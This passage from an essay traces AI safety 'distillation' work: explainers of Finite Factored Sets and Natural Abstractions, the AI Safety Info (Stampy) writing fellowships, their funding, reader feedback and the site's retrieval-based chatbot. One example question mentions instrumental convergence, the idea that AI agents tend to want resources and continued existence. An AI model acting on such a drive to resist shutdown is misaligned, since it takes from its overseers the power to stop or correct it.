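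This is one reader's impression, not based on a count of good and bad posts, although Adam Shimi had made much the same complaint in May 2022. "Call For Distillers" was apparently among the 168 posts, out of 5,330 published in 2022, that reached the final vote in LessWrong's review of that year.

One of the better results, Magdalena Wache's *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures* (2022), came out of Wentworth's MATS workshop. It explains a mathematical theory by Scott Garrabrant about inferring causes from data. The post starts with four shapes: a blue square, an orange square, a blue circle and an orange circle. Each combination of colour and form matches exactly one shape, so these two properties "factor" the set, much as 2 × 2 factors 4. The *history* of any other property is the smallest set of factors that determines it. If one property's history is only part of another's, the first property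 comes earlier, roughly as a cause precedes its effect. Properties whose histories do not overlap are independent.

Wache then applies this to two random bits, X and Y. The pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 have probabilities of 1%, 9%, 81% and 9%. X and Y are correlated, and a standard analysis with causal diagrams would not reveal whether X causes Y, Y causes X or something else causes both. Now let Z be 0 when the bits match and 1 when they differ. If X is 0, the chance that Z is 0 is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If X is 1, it is 9/(81 + 9), also 10%. X and Z are therefore independent and can serve as the factors. Y can only be worked out from both, so X comes before Y.

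A reader objected with a short program that chooses Y first, lets it influence X, and still produces the same four probabilities. Wache replied that the program works only because its numbers are exactly right, and that changing them slightly would make X and Z dependent. The inference thus assumes that independence in the data reflects the causal structure rather than coincidence. Wache's definition of a model includes this assumption, but the post does not draw attention to it. Another reader doubted that the assumption was safe for a variable like Z, constructed for the purpose.

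A member of LessWrong's team selected the post for promotion partly for its pictures, simple exercises and clear links to older work on causality. The same person found the pictures less helpful towards the end and came away with weaker intuitions about the causal part. Wache had not looked closely at how the theory applies to alignment, so the post leaves out the intended applications, which Wentworth wanted distillers to explain. Even so, LessWrong's index page for *Finite Factored Sets* shows 189 points for Wache's post and 157 for Garrabrant's original, which is about twice as long. Readers clearly wanted the explanation, though votes do not measure how well they understood it.

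Lang, Chan and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, covered a larger subject, a whole line of Wentworth's research that was scattered over many posts. The main hypothesis of that research is that very different minds will learn to summarise the world in similar ways. For example, a mouse fleeing a cat has to track where the cat is and which way it is moving, but can ignore its individual hairs, and the same would be true of most other creatures in that situation. The three checked their understanding with Wentworth in person and showed him a draft. They separated claims that his posts had not kept distinct, wrote out formal proofs of results he had only sketched, and then criticised the whole programme.

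The explainers objected, among other things, that the theorems hold only in infinite limits while real abstractions are finite, that several key claims lacked theoretical support, and that there had been few experiments. Wentworth largely accepted these points. He admitted he had been "a bit overexcited" when he made one claim, and later said the finite case was harder than he had expected. He defended his informal style, saying he preferred to add formality only once he knew which kind was right. This exchange supports the commenters who had doubted that distilling is separate from research, because the explainers could not have found the gaps without doing a lot of mathematics themselves.

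One reader was delighted to have a single post that made people understand Wentworth's work. In hindsight, one of the post's three writers was less sure of its value. The writer still thought it was a very good distillation, and had wanted to correct the overly optimistic view that many junior researchers had of the programme's progress. But interest in natural abstractions had since declined, so fewer people needed the explanation. The writer thought high-effort distillations could still be worthwhile, but would now focus on a few key points rather than try to be comprehensive.

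Neither Wache nor Leon Lang seems to have become a full-time distiller. They later wrote a paper on causality with Garrabrant and three others, which is listed on the *Natural abstractions* page of an online survey of AI safety research. Wentworth had expected this path from explaining to research to be common.

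## The paid writing fellowships at Stampy and AI Safety Info

One reader of *Call For Distillers* wanted an organisation to employ distillers, so that they would have mentors and some job security. The closest anyone came was a pair of three-month fellowships in 2023 at AI Safety Info, the question-and-answer site that Rob Miles started. Fellows received a monthly stipend and worked together on the site's answers. But most of their readers would be people curious about AI risk rather than researchers trying to follow one another's work.

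### One address for every newcomer

The site is also called Stampy, after a thought experiment about an AI that cares only about collecting stamps. Volunteers built it. In the February 2023 announcement, *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*, the organisers argued that directing someone to the right part of the field takes a lot of hard-to-find knowledge. They wanted a single link that anyone could give to a complete beginner, a sceptic with an objection or an engineer considering a career change.

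A list of frequently asked questions for so many readers tends to be too long to search, but shortening it would leave out questions some of them have. AI Safety Info therefore shows only a few questions at first. When a reader opens one, the site displays the answer and adds related questions to the page. Readers can also search in their own words or ask the editors for an answer that nobody has written yet. The organisers also meant the site to hold reference pages, including an overview of what each organisation in the field was working on.

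An answer is usually a few paragraphs with links to other material. That is enough to tell a beginner what infra-Bayesianism is for, but a researcher who wanted to use it would still have to read the difficult posts behind the links. Wentworth called for explanations that would help that researcher, though he took Miles as his model.

The organisers of the distillation fellowship did not mention Wentworth's post in their announcement. A reader asked whether two 2022 contests, one for AI safety arguments and one for public materials, had inspired it, and was told that they had not. The team had been building towards the platform for three years, and the contests had no clear outlet for submissions. That dates the project to about the start of 2020, well before Wentworth's call. Wentworth may have helped to make "distillation" the usual word for this kind of writing, but the only influence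 on record is that of Miles's work on Wentworth's description of the role.

### How the fellowships chose and paid their writers

People applied for the first fellowship by joining Miles's Discord server and doing the work. Until 6 March they could write new answers, improve old ones and comment on other applicants' drafts. The organisers planned to take up to five people. They looked for consistently good answers and useful feedback, which they measured partly by the stamp-shaped reactions users gave helpful comments. Applicants could also earn credit by organising working sessions, helping newcomers or discussing the guidelines for editors.

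The organisers could learn more about an applicant from a few weeks of this than the Berkeley judges could from a single essay, including whether the person could take criticism and improve someone else's text. But everyone who applied had to work unpaid, which suited people with time to spare. The organisers partly allowed for this by promising to take it into account if someone could commit only to a shorter period.

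Fellows received $2,500 a month for three months of full-time work. At 40 hours a week, that comes to about $14 an hour, less than Jacob's bounty would have paid Thomas Kwa, but a fellow could count on the money. Second-round fellows were to be remote contractors, so they would have colleagues and a steady income but little of the job security that Wentworth's commenter had hoped for.

The first fellowship began after Rick Schwall of Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, a funder, approached the team and offered to pay for it. AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, a funding application from autumn 2023, reports total fellowship funding of about $46,000 from Schwall's organisation and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the funders Wentworth had suggested to would-be distillers. Lightspeed Grants had offered another $75,000 for an additional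 fellowship but had not accepted a larger request to pay for software developers, who remained volunteers.

The second fellowship was due to run from 3 July to 2 October 2023, with at least five places at the same pay. This time the organisers selected people mainly through a write-a-thon held from 16 to 18 June with Apart Research, a group that runs AI safety hackathons. The best four entries would win $1,000, $600, $300 and $100, and one serious entry drawn at random would win $200.

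In its guide for participants, AISafety.info asked entrants to list, in order, the people who had helped most with their articles. Fellowship applicants also ranked the people they most wanted to work with. Someone could apply without having written an article if they had been useful to others, which makes sense for a site where several people revise the same page. However, such rankings may partly reward being friendly or visible, and most participants were not experts who could tell whether a helpful suggestion was also correct.

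The guide also allowed participants to have a language model write the first draft. They had to label these drafts and take responsibility for anything the model made up. The organisers advised against using a model for anyone who did not know the subject well enough to notice such errors. So by mid-2023, a distiller's work could consist of checking and rewriting a model's explanation.

Another event ran from 6 to 9 October, just after the second fellowship was due to end. *Join AISafety.info's Distillation Hackathon (Oct 6-9th)* (2023) described taking part in hackathons as "the basis for applying to future fellowships". It is unclear whether a third fellowship took place, though Lightspeed's offer would have been enough to pay ten people for three months.

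### Answers, visitors and complaints

When the team announced a "soft launch" on 5 October 2023, the site had 280 live answers and hundreds more in draft. The $100,000 in fellowship grants works out to about $360 per live answer, but this is a crude estimate. Volunteers had written a fair amount before the first fellowship, which makes the true cost per new answer higher, but the fellows also spent part of their time improving existing answers and writing drafts that had not yet gone live.

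The traffic figures are similarly rough. Around the time of the second fellowship, one team member put unique visitors at about 20,000 a month across the project's web addresses, and another described traffic as low. Around the soft launch, Steven Kaas, who led the fellows, reported 15,000 unique visitors over the previous 30 days, but cautioned that this was a poor guide to longer-term traffic. The team had avoided seeking much publicity because it wanted Miles to be satisfied with the quality before he sent his YouTube audience to the site.

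Opening the site to everyone made the answers harder to write. One reader, who was not an expert in AI, went through the section for newcomers as if they knew nothing about the subject. The first sentence was about AI systems becoming "increasingly capable", and the reader asked what kind of systems these were and what they were capable of. The next claim was that they might reach superhuman skill in many areas, and the reader asked how. The reader thought the site would probably lose someone who did not know the basics at this point.

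The reply accepted the point and promised to consider adding text and links. It also explained that an overview that justifies every claim gets too long, while a short one leaves gaps or covers too little. The same reader found it excessive that every instance of a term such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) was underlined and had a pop-up definition. But if only the first instance had a definition, someone who started reading lower down might miss it. Editors at AI Safety Info had to write for several kinds of reader at once, whereas Wentworth's distillers knew roughly what their readers already understood.

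Other complaints were about the expanding questions. One reader found that closing a question did not close the ones that had opened beneath it, so the page grew more cluttered with use. The reader also couldn't tell which question had led to which, and some seemed unrelated to the one above. They had imagined working through everything on a subject, but the design discouraged them. The team agreed that it was confusing and already planned to change it. The team suspected that the unrelated questions were either a bug or left over from something the reader had opened earlier.

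In its funding application, the AISafety.info team also worried that the site might never attract enough readers, that common views in the AI safety community could turn out to be wrong, and that readers could take away only half the message. Someone might be persuaded that AI will be very powerful but not that it is hard to align, and decide to help build it. Visitor numbers cannot reveal this kind of failure and, if anything, would make it look like success.

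### The "automated distiller"

Even several hundred answers leave most possible questions uncovered, so the team built a chatbot for uncommon questions and described it as an "automated distiller". In 2023 someone offered another bounty, of $5,000, for a conversational agent that could deal with the bad arguments about alignment that kept recurring on LessWrong. Under the bounty post, *Speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo*, the makers of the entry AlignmentSearch wrote that they planned to contact the Stampy team, and the site's chatbot later built on their program. The April 2023 slides *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* present the bounty alongside the project's existing Discord bot, curated answers and search tool.

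The chatbot uses a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The developers collect books, papers and blog posts on alignment and cut the text into pieces of a fixed size. They convert each piece into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When someone asks a question, the program converts it the same way and finds the closest passages. It then gives these passages to a language model and instructs it to answer from them and cite the sources.

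A visitor might ask, for example, why an AI would mind being switched off. The closest passage could come from a paper on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to want some of the same things, such as resources and continued existence. The visitor can find the paper without knowing the term. In an early version, visitors could also choose among three levels of difficulty. The program would retrieve the same passages at every level but request a simpler or more technical summary.

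People still chose which publications to include, wrote one-sentence definitions of common jargon, and supplied follow-up questions with human-written answers, which appeared on a darker background. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the chatbot gives a human-written answer wherever one exists and generates one otherwise, and it will sometimes "make stuff up". Readers can use the citations to check its answers, but a beginner who follows a link to a technical paper may not be able to tell whether the summary is faithful.

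A member of the project watched all the available screen recordings of chatbot sessions from early June to the beginning of August 2024 and described them in *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*. Much of the early activity came from the developers. Many visitors scrolled around briefly and left. Some chose a suggested question and seemed to read the answer, but fewer asked another, and those who did nearly always picked one of the suggestions.

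A smaller number asked their own questions. A visitor in São Paulo asked why a superintelligent AI would not simply change its objective to something easier, and a game programmer in Cape Town asked for advice about a possible move into AI safety. The reviewer thought the answers to such questions were satisfactory, and people who wrote in Spanish or Chinese also seemed content. This was one insider's opinion, and it was impossible to tell from the recordings what anyone had understood.

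One visitor to the site typed "What is instrumental convergence?" and received a generated answer, although the site already had one written by a person. Another followed a suggestion about "warning shots", early accidents that might alert people to the danger, and got a human-written answer one line long. The chatbot ran on Anthropic's Claude, and some of its replies gave its name as Claude. These problems came from the software or from unfinished pages, and most looked easy to fix.

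It is harder to say how far language models have reduced the need for human distillers. A commenter on the 2023 bounty expected carefully curated information to remain much more valuable than "even a somewhat good chatbot". That was a reasonable guess at the time, but models have improved greatly since. Unlike a written explanation, they also let a confused reader ask what a sentence means.

Human-written answers keep some advantages over chatbots. Everyone who reads a human-written answer sees the same text, so an expert can correct it once for all of them. A chatbot that searches published work also cannot retrieve what a researcher has not written down, such as the answers Kwa got by questioning Wentworth. This suggests language models are closer substitutes for independent distillers than for adjuncts, although a researcher could give a model rough notes and ask for a draft. A good test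 would be to give some readers a human explanation and others a generated one, then have both groups apply the idea to a new problem.

### The appeal for money and the site's present state

People at AI Safety Info kept writing after the fellowships. LessWrong's *AI Alignment Intro Materials*, an index of posts, lists several of AI Safety Info's introductory articles from April and May 2025, including one arguing that superintelligent AI may follow soon after human-level AI. These articles belong to *Intro to AI safety*, a series that argues step by step that AI poses an existential risk and links to other answers on the site for details. A later count found more than 300 articles on the site, not many more than the 280 of October 2023, so the effort seems to have gone largely into better introductions rather than wider coverage. Little is known about what the fellows did next, so it is hard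 to judge whether distilling led people into research, as the organisers hoped.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant evaluations for wealthy donors, recommended $60,000 for AI Safety Info in its 2024 round but did not list the project among its 2025 grants. By February 2026 the team had published an appeal, AISafety.info's *Keep Stampy Alive*, which began "Stampy is about to die." The project normally spent about $12,000 a month but was now down to a "skeleton crew" and $6,000 a month.

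The team asked for $40,000, enough for another three or four months. It promised to finish a video with Miles and an improved chatbot that would satisfy the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established alignment organisation. With more money, it would make further videos, translate articles, run outreach events and write more answers. The appeal did not mention fellowships, although AISafety.info's general donation page still described them as the purpose of donations, in much the same words as in 2023.

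The appeal had raised $375 from five supporters by February and $395 by May, about 1% of its target. The Survival and Flourishing Fund then recommended two sets of grants to AI Safety Info in its 2026 round, totaling $81,000 from each of two donors, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A further $26,000 is probably a matching pledge, which a donor pays only if other people give too. Without it, the $162,000 would cover a little over 13 months at the project's usual rate of spending.
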